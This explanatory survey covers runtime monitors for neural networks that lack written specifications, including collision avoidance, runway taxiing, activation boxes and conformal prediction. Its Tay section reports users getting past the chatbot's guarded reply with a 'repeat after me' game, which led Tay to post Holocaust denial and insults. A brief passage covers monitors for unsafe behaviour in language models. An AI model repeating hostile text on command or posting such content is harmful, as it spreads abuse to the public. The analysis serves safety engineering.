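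Requiring robustness everywhere would be worse, because no useful detector could meet the criterion. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, at most 20 small steps lead from any image to any other, for example from an empty aisle to an aisle with a person in it. If the answer must not change at any step, it must be the same for all images. The engineer therefore has to decide where robustness should hold, which means choosing a set of inputs, the same task that nobody could do for images.

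### Bounds on small control networks

Experts can write criteria for some networks. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration explored a version that uses 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. The inputs include the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and the speeds of both aircraft. The output is one of five pieces of advice: turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or "clear of conflict".

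Cordeiro and colleagues report that the engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for verifiers to check. Under one of them, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Formally, the property is a range for each of the five inputs and a condition on the output. An engineer can read it, argue about it and correct it because every number has a unit and a meaning.

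ACAS Xu avoids these difficulties because its networks don't have to perceive anything. As Girard-Satabin and colleagues note, other equipment has already detected and located the intruder. If that equipment were a camera and a network, "straight ahead" would be another network's estimate, like $d$ in the warehouse.

Bounds on outputs alone can be set for any network, but they catch only gross faults, as does the range of plausible speeds in Wei and Liu's motion test.

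### Specifications that fit only the examples

If nobody can describe the valid inputs, verifiers can at least draw a small region around each labelled example and prove that the network gives the right answer throughout it. The specification is then the union of those regions. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that such a specification is overfitted, a word that normally describes a model that fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on anything new.

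Geng and colleagues tested this criticism on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. For every digit, even the two most similar images were further apart than 0.05, the largest $\varepsilon$ in a 2021 competition for verification tools, and regions of that radius around the training images covered 0% of the test images. The regions can't be enlarged freely either. Within a distance of 0.2 from one training image of a 1, they found an altered version that the network classified as an 8, so any provable region around that image must have a radius smaller than 0.2.

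Criteria are hard to write partly because the distance measure doesn't match how people judge similarity, and no one has a formula for how people do it. Shifting a handwritten 1 sideways by one pixel can turn some pixels from almost black to almost white, a change close to 1, although any reader would see the same digit. Changing every pixel by 0.04 counts as a much smaller change.

Local robustness protects against small, deliberate changes to known images, as it was meant to, but it fails as a general definition of correct behaviour. A runtime monitor that accepted the network's output only inside the regions where robustness had been proven would have rejected every MNIST test image, so the system would always have used its fallback.

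The labels can also be wrong. One MNIST test image shown in a paper by Geng and colleagues looks like a 1 but is labeled 7. They conclude that writing a proper specification over the inputs is no easier than programming a solution to the original problem, and they look for a specification in the network's internal activity instead.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues try another way around the missing description, for networks that learn from simulated images. A simulator $g$ turns a list of parameters $s$, such as the weather and the position of each pedestrian, into an image. The truth is in the parameters, so the requirement on the network $f$ becomes

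$$\forall s:\; \Phi(s,\, f(g(s)))$$

Here $\Phi$ might mean "the network's output takes account of every pedestrian listed in $s$". Girard-Satabin and colleagues proved a property of this kind for a toy version of a car's vision system. The proof covers every image the simulator could produce, but it defines "pedestrian" as whatever the simulator draws as one. The proof also doesn't help with runtime monitoring, because a real camera image comes without a list of parameters.

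### Judging the vehicle instead of the classifier

Researchers in formal methods propose specifying the behavior of the whole system instead of the network, because engineers can often write that down. For example, "The car keeps a safe distance from every object" does not require a definition of a pedestrian. If the network mistakes a cyclist for a motorcyclist, the mistake is harmless as long as the car still keeps its distance.

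A criterion for the whole machine can also show how good the network has to be. By the earlier calculation, a warehouse robot travelling at 4 m/s must start braking 6.82 m from a person who is standing still. The detector therefore has to find everyone by that distance, but it doesn't need to recognise someone 30 m away. It can also mistake a person for a pallet without violating the criterion, if the robot slows down for pallets too.

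The engineers could go further and drop the word "person" from the rule. "Never exceed 2 m/s within 3 m of anything" needs only the laser scanner, so the monitor would no longer depend on a neural network. But in an aisle 4 m wide, a robot is always within 2 m of a rack, so it could never exceed 2 m/s. The engineers could give the monitor a map of the racks and have it treat everything else as a person. The robot would then slow down for abandoned pallets, which is tolerable, but the monitor might miss someone standing flat against a rack.

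A requirement on the whole machine is easier to monitor than to prove. Păsăreanu and colleagues split the traffic-light requirement into two contracts. The first, that the car stops whenever the network reports red, concerns ordinary braking software. They can prove the second, that the network reports red when the light is red, only in regions around labelled images, which brings back the overfitting problem. Outside those regions, they propose that a runtime guard switch the car to a safe response. A monitor of the whole machine doesn't need the second contract if it can measure what the machine is doing in some other way.

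The reply also applies only to machines with physical effects. A network that suggests diagnoses to a doctor or writes messages to the public has no physical quantity, such as braking distance, to check.

### A camera on the runway

NASA researchers and a colleague at Boeing applied the approach to a system that steers an unmanned aircraft as it taxis along a runway. A camera on the wing photographs the runway, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple controller with fixed settings then steers the front wheel. All the tests took place in the X-Plane flight simulator.

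The criterion for the whole system is that the aircraft must never stray more than a set distance from the centreline. He, Schumann and Yu's *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* used a statistical tool to vary the aircraft's starting position and heading and find when it complied. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50 feet. The network was the same throughout, so the success rate means little until someone justifies the limit from the width of the runway.

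Judging the whole system turned out to be more lenient than judging the network alone. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) compared two trained networks. One had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other made substantial errors far out on the opposite side. Both steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller could tolerate their errors.

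The analysis also exposed weaknesses that no one had written a rule about. The designers had trained the network on images from 9 a.m. At 8 a.m. the runway was too dark for it, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow lay across the picture and the system effectively stopped working. A speck of dirt on the lens was harmless in most places but dangerous near the horizon or the front wheel. He and Schumann turned these findings into rules for a monitor that reads its signals once a second. Some of them are:

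| Rule | What the monitor reads | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The estimates stay within set ranges | Network output | A wrong estimate can be within range |
| The estimates neither freeze nor jump | Network output | An error can grow smoothly |
| The aircraft is not right of centre and heading further right for over 10 seconds | Network output | The network may place it left of centre |
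| The aircraft makes progress down the runway | Navigation system | It may be progressing towards the edge |
| Local time is between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. | Clock | The light may be poor at noon |
| Dirt does not stay in a high-risk part of the image | Camera image | Other faults can mislead the network |

If a rule fails, the monitor can switch to the other network when the analysis shows that the other network handles that problem better. Otherwise the monitor uses a fallback, such as stopping the aircraft and calling a remote operator. A taxiing aircraft can stop safely, unlike the NF-15B in flight.

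The constants in the rules are somewhat questionable. An aircraft rolling at 5 m/s, the upper limit in one of the rules, with its nose 10° off the centreline moves almost 9 m sideways in 10 seconds. This is most of the 40-foot limit (about 12 m), so the third rule may respond too late if the aircraft is already off centre. The time window is also generous, since He and Schumann report that performance drops after 2 p.m., and He and colleagues had earlier found it satisfactory only until about 1 p.m. Time of day is only a proxy for brightness and shadows, which also depend on clouds and the season.

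### How does the monitor know where the aircraft is?

During the analysis, the simulator supplied the aircraft's true position. Nothing supplies it on a real runway, and He and Schumann state that the monitor's signals "cannot contain ground truth values". The first three rules use the network's own estimate of the position instead.

Suppose the aircraft is 12 m to the right of the centreline and a shadow makes the network output 1 m. The estimate is within range. If the error built up gradually, the estimate never jumped, and small movements keep it from freezing. The rule about the right-hand side isn't triggered, because 1 m is close to the centre. The estimate satisfies all the rules that depend on the network while the aircraft is about to break the only criterion that matters.

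A second source of evidence would help, as it would have on Flight 903. He and Schumann add a navigation component such as GPS, although they do not treat its measurements as verified. This component doesn't have to be accurate enough to steer by. If a receiver is normally within 3 m of the true position and puts the aircraft 11 m from the centreline while the network estimates 1 m, one of them is badly wrong. The monitor can't determine which, but the disagreement is good reason to stop the aircraft. He and Schumann's list includes one such comparison, between the network's estimates and the navigation system's starting position, but it applies only when tracking begins. Extending it to the whole run would be the most valuable addition to the list.

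The networks in this case were frozen. If they had kept learning, the speed limit and the comparison with GPS would have remained valid, but the map of dangerous dirt, the time window and the rules for choosing between networks would not, because they came from analysing two particular sets of weights. Each simulated run took about three minutes, so a thousand runs would take 50 hours on one simulator, which is far too long to repeat after every update.

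### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours, by which time it had posted tweets denying the Holocaust and insulting a game developer. Rueß uses Tay as a cautionary tale, and it is also a good case for testing which limits someone could have written for it.

In its first statement, reproduced in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), Microsoft called Tay a machine learning project and described its inappropriate replies as "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". In an apology two days after the launch, the company blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability. It promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent that conflicted with its principles and values. No monitor could check a tweet against that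 promise, because it only states a purpose.

Tay did have some limits. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reported that Microsoft had apparently not filtered specific terms, but company sources told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity (*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*). Tay also gave prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects. In one exchange described by BuzzFeed News, a user failed to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark, then started a game of "repeat after me", in which Tay would post whatever the user typed. The game gave the user another way to get the remark, which Tay's cautious reply had not blocked.

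Several criteria would have been easy to write, and all of them could have blocked a message before Tay posted it:

- **No message may contain a word on a banned list.** An expert whom Ingram quotes suggested this. It would have stopped some of the insults. But when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up, and none of those words would be on any list. The reply is offensive only in combination with the question.
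- **No message may copy what a user has just written.** The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies, according to flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*. This rule would have blocked those, along with some harmless games.
- **No more than a set number of messages per minute.** This would have made no difference on the first day. But when Microsoft switched Tay back on by accident a week later, it got stuck posting the same sentence several times a second, and a rate limit would have stopped it at once.

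None of these rules amounts to "do not be offensive", and the answer about the Holocaust passes all three. The same expert suggested having people check every message for the first few days, even though this would slow replies. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours, or 100 a minute. If each took ten seconds to read, 17 people would have had to read without a break, and they would still have needed to agree on what counted as offensive. Modern language-model agents can be held to explicit limits on their actions, such as which files they may delete, but criteria for what they say are still hard to write.

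Tay may have been an online learner, but this is less certain than most retellings suggest. Microsoft promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and a company researcher told BuzzFeed News much the same before the launch. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would record its conversations in order to adapt its speech to particular people. It could have done this by changing the network's weights or by storing a file on each user, and Microsoft has not published enough detail to settle which. It is also not publicly known whether "repeat after me" was a built-in feature or something Tay had picked up, and copying a sentence requires no learning. A ban on copying would have worked either way, because the monitor only has to compare two pieces of text.

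## Can a monitor learn the missing criterion from data?

Engineers who can't write a criterion usually have plenty of examples. The warehouse's engineers can't define a person in pixels, but they have thousands of hand-labelled images that the network classified correctly. A program can summarise those images and raise an alarm when a new one doesn't fit the summary. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, describe this as a move from checking behaviour to "data-based verification".

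Such a summary is a proxy criterion because the monitor's verdict depends on how closely a case resembles the examples, not on whether the network's answer is right.

### Boxes around a network's activity

Each neuron in a network outputs a number, its activation, for every input. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) assume that the last few layers of a network respond similarly to inputs of the same class. To build their monitor, they run the network on its training images and keep the ones it classifies correctly. For each class, they record the lowest and highest activation of every neuron, and these ranges together form a box.

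Suppose the layer they watch has two neurons, and three images of pallets produce the activations (0.2, 0.8), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.9). The box for "pallet" is then

$$[0.2,\,0.4] \times [0.6,\,0.9]$$

In service, when the network labels a new image "pallet", the monitor checks whether the image's activations lie in that box. Activations of (0.7, 0.3) lie outside, so the monitor rejects the label and the robot slows down. But if an image of a crouching worker produces activations of (0.35, 0.7) and the network labels it "pallet", the monitor accepts the label.

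Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A point outside the box differs from every example used to draw it, but a point inside may still belong to another class. Because the box bounds each neuron separately, it also contains points such as (0.21, 0.61), where both activations are low, although in the three examples one was high whenever the other was low. To reduce this empty space, Henzinger and colleagues sort the examples into clusters and draw a smaller box around each cluster. They can also monitor several layers and accept an input only if it falls inside a box at every layer.

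The method takes little compute. On a laptop, a monitor covering four layers checked 10,000 images of handwritten digits in about two seconds. An earlier method, which records only whether each neuron is on or off, took 17 seconds with one layer and ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the boxes on datasets of digits, clothing, small photographs and German traffic signs. They trained networks on some of the classes in each dataset, then showed them all the classes. When they also used the test images of the known classes to draw the boxes, the false alarms disappeared and the monitor still detected about as many unknown classes. The false alarms had to disappear, because a box always contains the examples used to draw it. The traffic sign dataset had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to cover normal variation, so the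 researchers had to enlarge the boxes by 10%.

Wu and colleagues add boxes drawn around the network's known mistakes. If an input falls in both kinds of box, the verdict is "uncertain". If the engineers had already known about the worker at (0.35, 0.7), the monitor would have flagged similar cases. However, a good network makes few mistakes for the monitor to learn from. The digit network in their experiments classified 99.76% of its 60,000 training images correctly, which leaves about 144 mistakes across ten classes.

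Wu and colleagues tested their monitors on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing, which a digit network should never accept. The monitors raised very few false alarms, but they let through a great many pictures of clothing until the researchers shrank the boxes. Boxes can also be too small. A box around a single example accepts little else, and the researchers call such boxes pointless.

### Confidence, distance and consistency

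Machine learning researchers have a separate family of methods for detecting distribution shift. The simplest uses the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) show in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that confidence alone is not enough. They gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on digits, and for around 4,000 of them its confidence in some digit was between 0.95 and 1. The network has to spread its probability over the ten digits, and it was not trained to give low confidence to images that aren't digits.

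One remedy is to divide the network's raw scores $x_i$ by a constant $T$, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}}$$

With $T = 3$ and a rule that rejects any answer below 0.6, the detector filtered out much of the clothing and still accepted the digits.

Other detectors measure how far an input's activations lie from the average for known inputs. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how neurons vary together. By this measure, (0.21, 0.61) in the pallet example is about twice as far from the average as any of the three examples, even though it lies inside the box. Someone still has to choose a cut-off. A common choice for a single neuron is three standard deviations, which covers 99.7% of values if they follow a bell curve. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which does not require a bell curve but guarantees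 only 89% for the same cut-off.

Their tutorial also covers checks that ignore the network's internals. Objects don't normally vanish between two video frames, so a monitor can raise an alarm if the network detects a person in nine frames but not in the tenth. This rule means the same thing after the weights change, which makes it attractive for an online learner. However, it can't detect a person the network misses in every frame.

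### A second network as the specification

Another approach is to let a second network stand in for the phrase nobody can define. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, take a car that must slow down whenever a stop sign appears. They train a specification network $g$ only to recognise stop signs, and require of the driving network $f$ that, for every image $x$,

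$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}$$

The formula is as precise as the warehouse speed limit, but "stop sign" now means whatever $g$ recognises as one.

Xie and colleagues used such formulas to verify small networks before deployment, in 2,200 tasks. In one group of tasks, $f$ had to name the right class whenever $g$ recognised it. Every traffic-sign network passed, possibly because the images were only 16 pixels square. For the digit networks, the tool found a counterexample in every run except one, which timed out. A counterexample is an image on which the two networks disagree, and $g$ may be the one that is wrong.

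A monitor could use the same formula at runtime by running both networks on each camera image. This helps less if the networks make the same mistakes. The warehouse detector misses one person in a thousand, or about one every five days. Suppose a second detector misses one in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same person about once in 500 days. But if the people the first detector misses are mostly wearing dark coats in dark aisles, the second may miss half of them too, so both would miss the same person about once every ten days. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training the specification network on different data, preferably with a different architecture.

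If $g$ stays frozen, the criterion doesn't change as $f$ keeps learning. But once $f$ has learned to recognise a kind of sign that $g$ has never seen, the formula can't check how $f$ responds to it, and a rule requiring the two networks to agree would raise an alarm every time $f$ recognised one.

### Rules mined from past failures

Boxes and specification networks are hard for people to inspect. Brunello, Della Monica and colleagues (2023), in *Monitors That Learn From Failures*, instead search records of past failures for short rules in signal temporal logic. Their search starts with 100 candidate formulas, then repeatedly combines and alters them, favouring those that best separate the run-up to a failure from normal operation. One rule for hard drives in a data centre was

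$$\Box^{[0,2]}(\text{temperature} > 45.6) \;\land\; \Diamond^{[2,3]}(\text{uncorrectable sectors} > 0.32)$$

Time is in days. The formula describes bad behaviour, so the monitor raises an alarm when a drive satisfies it. This happens if the drive stays above 45.6 °C for three days and has at least one uncorrectable sector on the third or fourth day.

The monitor can use one rule to find another that detects a problem sooner. During training, a rule about read and write errors correctly predicted that a drive would fail. A search of the readings before that alarm then found that the disk head had repeatedly flown at an unsafe height. This reading gave earlier warning of the failure, although the specification for the drives' sensors doesn't treat it as critical.

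Brunello and colleagues also tested the method on simulated jet engines and a simulated chemical plant. In the plant test runs, it caught every fault and raised no false alarms. Across the three datasets, it performed about as well on average as earlier methods, mostly neural networks, whose alarms came without explanations.

An engineer can read a mined rule, consider whether 45.6 °C makes sense, and delete the rule if it doesn't. A rule kept after this review is much closer to a criterion that someone wrote. It still covers only the kinds of failure that happened often enough to show up in the data, and fewer than 1% of the drives' records ended in failure.

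### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

The main objection to all these monitors, and to boxes and shift detectors in particular, is that resemblance to past examples is neither sufficient nor necessary for a correct answer. The crouching worker at (0.35, 0.7) shows that it is not sufficient. To see that it is not necessary, suppose the network's next layer computes the score

$$2a_1 - a_2 + b$$

from the two activations. An update adds 0.3 to each activation, which raises the score by 0.3, and lowers $b$ by 0.3. The network then gives exactly the same answers as before. But the three pallet images now produce (0.5, 1.1), (0.7, 0.9) and (0.6, 1.2), and the monitor rejects all of them.

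Henzinger and colleagues treat finding mistakes on familiar inputs, called failure prediction, as a separate task from detecting unfamiliar inputs. Failure prediction matters at least as much for safety, since a network can also be wrong about ordinary pictures.

Recent evaluations give the objection some support. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) compares monitors by how much they improve safety and how much hazard remains. Two standard learned monitors were no better at detecting perception errors in general than one that raised alarms at random. Results were better when the monitors had to catch only errors that could cause a hazard. One of the two then had the highest safety gain of any monitor, but several monitors often disengaged the driving functions. A monitor using human-readable fuzzy rules removed about as much hazard while interrupting less.

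In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin and Dutta (2025) conclude that a monitor should predict harm directly, because an unfamiliar scene may be safe to drive through. Their monitor predicts where cars will go and whether they will break a written rule against collisions. It keeps learning while in use and adjusts its error margins with a statistical method called conformal prediction. In two case studies with racing cars, it caught most violations in time but also raised some false alarms. The method works because someone could write "no collision" as a criterion, so it would not help the network that has to tell a worker from a pallet, which has no such criterion.

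*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) examines monitors that read a language model's inputs and outputs and flag unsafe behaviour. It starts from the premise that unusual situations can fool the monitor as well as the model. Developers have already trained the available monitors on vast collections of unsafe examples, so an evaluator can't easily tell which situations are new to them. The study therefore trains new monitors on a deliberately restricted set of examples and tests them on what was left out.

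### Asking a person for labels

A monitor can also pass doubtful cases to a person and learn from the answers. *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback* (Lukina, 2023) argues for this because a monitor may fail to recognise anything beyond its specification. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020) had already presented such a system, built from the boxes.

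Their monitor replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance. In the pallet example, the neuron on the horizontal axis has an average activation of 0.3, and the box extends 0.1 to either side. An input at (0.45, 0.8) is 0.15 from that average, or 1.5 times as far as the box extends. The other neuron's activation is well within its range, so the monitor uses 1.5, the larger of the two ratios. Because this exceeds the starting threshold of 1, the monitor requests the correct label from a person.

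If the person says "pallet", the warning was false. After too many false warnings, the monitor moves its cluster centres and raises the threshold. If the person names something else, the system stores the image. When it has enough images of a new class, it retrains a copy of the network to recognise that class and extends the monitor to match.

Lukina and colleagues started with networks that knew about half the classes in each dataset, and limited the number of questions to 5% of the training images, or 10% for the largest dataset. They measured precision, the share of warnings that were right. For comparison, they ran the same system with ordinary boxes, with a confidence threshold of 0.9 and with random warnings:

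| Dataset | Distance monitor | Boxes | Confidence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

With half the classes unknown, a random warning is right about half the time at first (see the random column), so a precision of 0.54 for boxes on clothing is barely better than chance. The distance monitor was clearly better on three of these datasets and on small photographs, where it reached 0.75, compared with 0.61 for boxes.

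Unfamiliar inputs are much rarer in most real systems, a case Lukina and colleagues leave to future work. If a monitor catches 80% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, 94% of its warnings are right when half the inputs are unfamiliar. When one input in a hundred is unfamiliar, that figure drops to 14%, and a person checking the warnings would mostly confirm that the network was right.

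The retrained networks did well on simple images. After learning the missing digits, the network classified 97% of test images correctly, compared with 99% for one trained on all ten digits from the start. On photographs, accuracy was only 54%, compared with 79%.

The person sees only the images the monitor flags. A false warning can therefore raise the threshold, but a mistake that the monitor accepts can't lower it, because nobody labels that image. While it runs, the system can estimate how many of its warnings are right, but not how many mistakes it has missed.

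### The recalibration dilemma

Online learning makes the problem worse because the learner's updates change what the monitor measures. In the pallet example, the old box rejects every familiar pallet after the update, so the engineers have to redraw it. A fixed monitor raises false alarms as the learner changes, but a monitor that is updated along with the learner may come to accept the learner's mistakes.

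The second problem arises in different ways, depending on where the new examples come from. The easiest source is the day's traffic, with the network's own answers as labels. Suppose the network mistakes a crouching worker at (0.6, 0.5) for a pallet. The original box would reject that point. If the engineers redraw the box that night around everything the network called a pallet, it stretches to [0.2, 0.6] × [0.5, 0.9], and the monitor accepts the same mistake from the next morning. They could leave out the inputs the monitor rejected, but then the box could never follow a real change.

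Brunello and colleagues face the same choice with mined rules. While running, their system adds a new rule only if it rarely raises an alarm on a fixed collection of normal runs. They acknowledge that this collection doesn't reflect later upgrades and wear, and suggest adding recent normal runs to it. But if a data centre's cooling slowly deteriorates, runs from overheated drives that haven't failed yet will enter the collection as normal, and the system may then discard the rules that would have warned about those drives.

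A safer method is to keep the original hand-labelled images and run them through the updated network. For the three pallets, this gives a new box of [0.5, 0.7] × [0.9, 1.2] without using the network's own predictions. This method corrects for changes in the weights but not in the warehouse. If the supplier switches to blue plastic pallets and the network learns to recognise them, the monitor may keep rejecting them until a person labels some, because the stored images contain none.

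Engineers could also freeze the layers up to the one they watch and let only the later layers learn. The box then stays valid as a test of whether an input is familiar, but it provides no evidence about what the later layers have learned to do with that input.

Recalibration also takes time. In the experiments by Lukina and colleagues, rebuilding the monitor on a laptop after the network had learned a new class took about a minute for digits and 41 minutes for photographs. Until the rebuild finishes, the system has to pause its learning or run with a monitor built for earlier weights.

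### What a measured error rate is worth

Defenders of these monitors can accept most of this, because an imperfect monitor may still prevent harm and engineers can measure how imperfect it is. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that a monitor is easier to test than the network it watches. To test a shift detector, for instance, engineers can deliberately alter some images and count how many the detector flags. They also propose recording monitors' verdicts over time to estimate how often each part of a system fails, as engineers do in other high-stakes fields.

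The reply is good when a false alarm does little harm. Suppose a monitor catches 40% of the people whom the warehouse detector misses, and the robot slows down each time. The robot then misses someone about once every eight days instead of every five, and nobody has to define what counts as a person.

A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of images from a camera taking ten a second would raise one false alarm every ten seconds on average. To bring that down to one an hour, it could wrongly flag only one image in 36,000.

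A log of verdicts records how often the monitor raised an alarm, which differs from how often the network was wrong. To estimate how many mistakes the monitor misses, someone has to check a random sample of the answers it accepted. If 300 checks turn up no mistakes, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the error rate among accepted answers still extends to 1.2%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,700 checks without a mistake. A few people could do that in a week for a frozen model, but the warehouse robot's weights change after every trip, so the estimate would be out of date before they finished.

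## Can a statistical guarantee replace a criterion?

The warehouse monitor reported the robot's violation too late to prevent it. An engineer can correct the delay with a braking formula. Where no formula exists, a program can learn from recorded runs to predict the next few seconds, but some of its predictions will be wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses past prediction errors to choose a margin large enough to cover the error with a stated probability. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to properties in signal temporal logic (STL).

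### A margin from past errors

The engineers first record complete runs of the robot and set some of them aside for calibration. They cut each calibration run off partway and let the program predict the rest. They then compute the robustness score $\rho$, the margin by which a run satisfies the property, for both the predicted run and the real one. The error is the difference:

$$R = \rho_{\text{predicted}} - \rho_{\text{actual}}$$

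A positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic. With $K$ calibration runs and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the margin $C$ is the $p$-th smallest error, where

$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

With 99 calibration runs and a 5% allowance, $p$ is 95. Suppose the 95th smallest error is 0.4. If the program predicts a score of 0.5 for the run in progress, the true score is at least 0.1 with probability at least 95%, and the monitor approves the run. If it predicts 0.3, subtracting 0.4 leaves −0.1, and the monitor issues a warning.

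The proof ranks the new run's error together with the 99 old ones. If the new run comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It exceeds the 95th smallest old error only if it lands in one of the top five places. The proof holds for any predictor, though a poor one has large errors and therefore a large margin.

The 95% is an average over possible future runs and over the sets of 99 calibration runs the engineers could have recorded. In practice they record one set and keep using it, and about one set in twenty would give a margin large enough for less than 91% of future runs. Recording more calibration runs reduces this variation between sets.

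The 95% also applies to all the runs the monitor watches, so the share of approvals that are right can be lower. Suppose the monitor watches 1,000 runs and approves only 100 of them. On average, up to 50 of the 1,000 runs have errors larger than the margin, and the theorem allows all 50 to be among the approved ones.

### Tests on an aircraft and a car

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in simulators with a 5% allowance. In one test, the monitor had to predict whether an F-16 would stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. In the others, a car drove through a long left turn under one of two neural network controllers. The first controller imitated expert driving, and the second used a learned barrier function. The car had to stay near the centre of its lane, and in a separate property it had to return there promptly after drifting. Each row covers 100 test runs:

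| System and property | Calibration runs | Error within margin | No false approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 5,680 | 96 | 100 |
| Car (imitation), stay near centre | 200 | 95 | 99 |
| Car (barrier), stay near centre | 200 | 95 | 100 |
| Car (imitation), return to centre | 200 | 98 | 99 |
| Car (barrier), return to centre | 200 | 92 | 98 |

The 92 is within the variation expected by chance over 100 runs. The last column slightly overstates the monitor's performance, because it also counts runs the monitor did not approve as "no false approval".

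A second version of the method puts a margin around each predicted position and then takes the worst case. This is more cautious, but it can show which part of a long formula is at risk of being violated. It also needs far more data. The F-16 prediction covers 200 time steps, so each step gets 1/200 of the 5% allowance, and a finite margin requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the first version. Lindemann and colleagues used only the first version on the car because its simulator runs in real time, which makes runs slow to collect.

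### Someone still has to write the property

The 750-metre limit did not come from the data. Lindemann and colleagues rightly count it as an advantage that engineers can switch to another property without retraining the predictor, since the predictor forecasts positions and the property separately determines which positions are bad. But a forecast that the robot will drive into a worker at 1.9 m/s would still satisfy the warehouse speed rule, and the approval would now include a probability.

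The margin doesn't cover perception errors either, unless the engineers measure the true distances with separate equipment during calibration. If they calibrate against the robot's own sensor log instead, an error is the difference between the distance the program predicted and the distance the detector later reported, so a worker whom the detector misses throughout the run adds nothing to it.

Conformal prediction handles uncertainty about the future, but someone must still supply the criterion. The method helps when the model is frozen and the property is written down, because the monitor can warn early and the engineers know roughly how often it will be too optimistic.

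### Why learning breaks the guarantee

The rank argument requires the 100 runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent runs of a frozen robot in an unchanging warehouse are exchangeable. After an update, the new run comes from a changed robot, so it is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose the robot has learned to take corners faster, and the predictor, trained on slower cornering, is now too optimistic by 0.6 on most trips. The margin of 0.4 is then too small on those trips, even though the engineers calculated it correctly.

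An update can also change how people behave. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The car had to plan around a tube, a region that should contain the pedestrian's whole path 90% of the time. When the tube's width was fixed, the share of paths inside it fell to near zero. Recalculating the width from 1,000 new runs after every update also failed at first, because each new width was based on the car's previous policy. The share recovered only once the car's plan had stopped changing much.

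Their repair widens the tube before each update takes effect:

$$r_{j+1} = q_j + \beta\,\|\pi_{j+1} - \pi_j\|$$

Here $q_j$ is the width measured under the current policy $\pi_j$, and $\beta$ limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift for a given change in the car's plan. The method kept coverage at the target throughout. But someone has to know or estimate $\beta$ and choose a wide enough first tube without any data. The method also ran each policy 1,000 times before changing it. The warehouse robot updates after every trip, so it makes only one trip with each set of weights. It could save up its updates and apply them once a month, but then it would be a series of frozen models.

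Ignoring an update does not always cause collisions. In a second simulation, with drones, every method avoided them, including the methods that ignored the updates. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves and hardly reacted to the change.

### Repairs that assume a limited change

In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assume a limit $\varepsilon$ on the distance between the distribution of runs in service and the distribution of calibration runs. If the distance is total variation, one of those they allow, no event's probability can differ between the two distributions by more than $\varepsilon$. In the example with 99 runs, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.03 reduces the guarantee from 95% to 92%, and the engineers would have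 to use the 98th smallest error to restore the 95% guarantee. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, even the largest of the 99 errors guarantees only 94%.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often don't know $\varepsilon$ exactly beforehand. It is even harder to know for an online learner, because the limit has to hold for every set of weights the system might reach. Proving that would require already knowing a good deal about what the learner will do.

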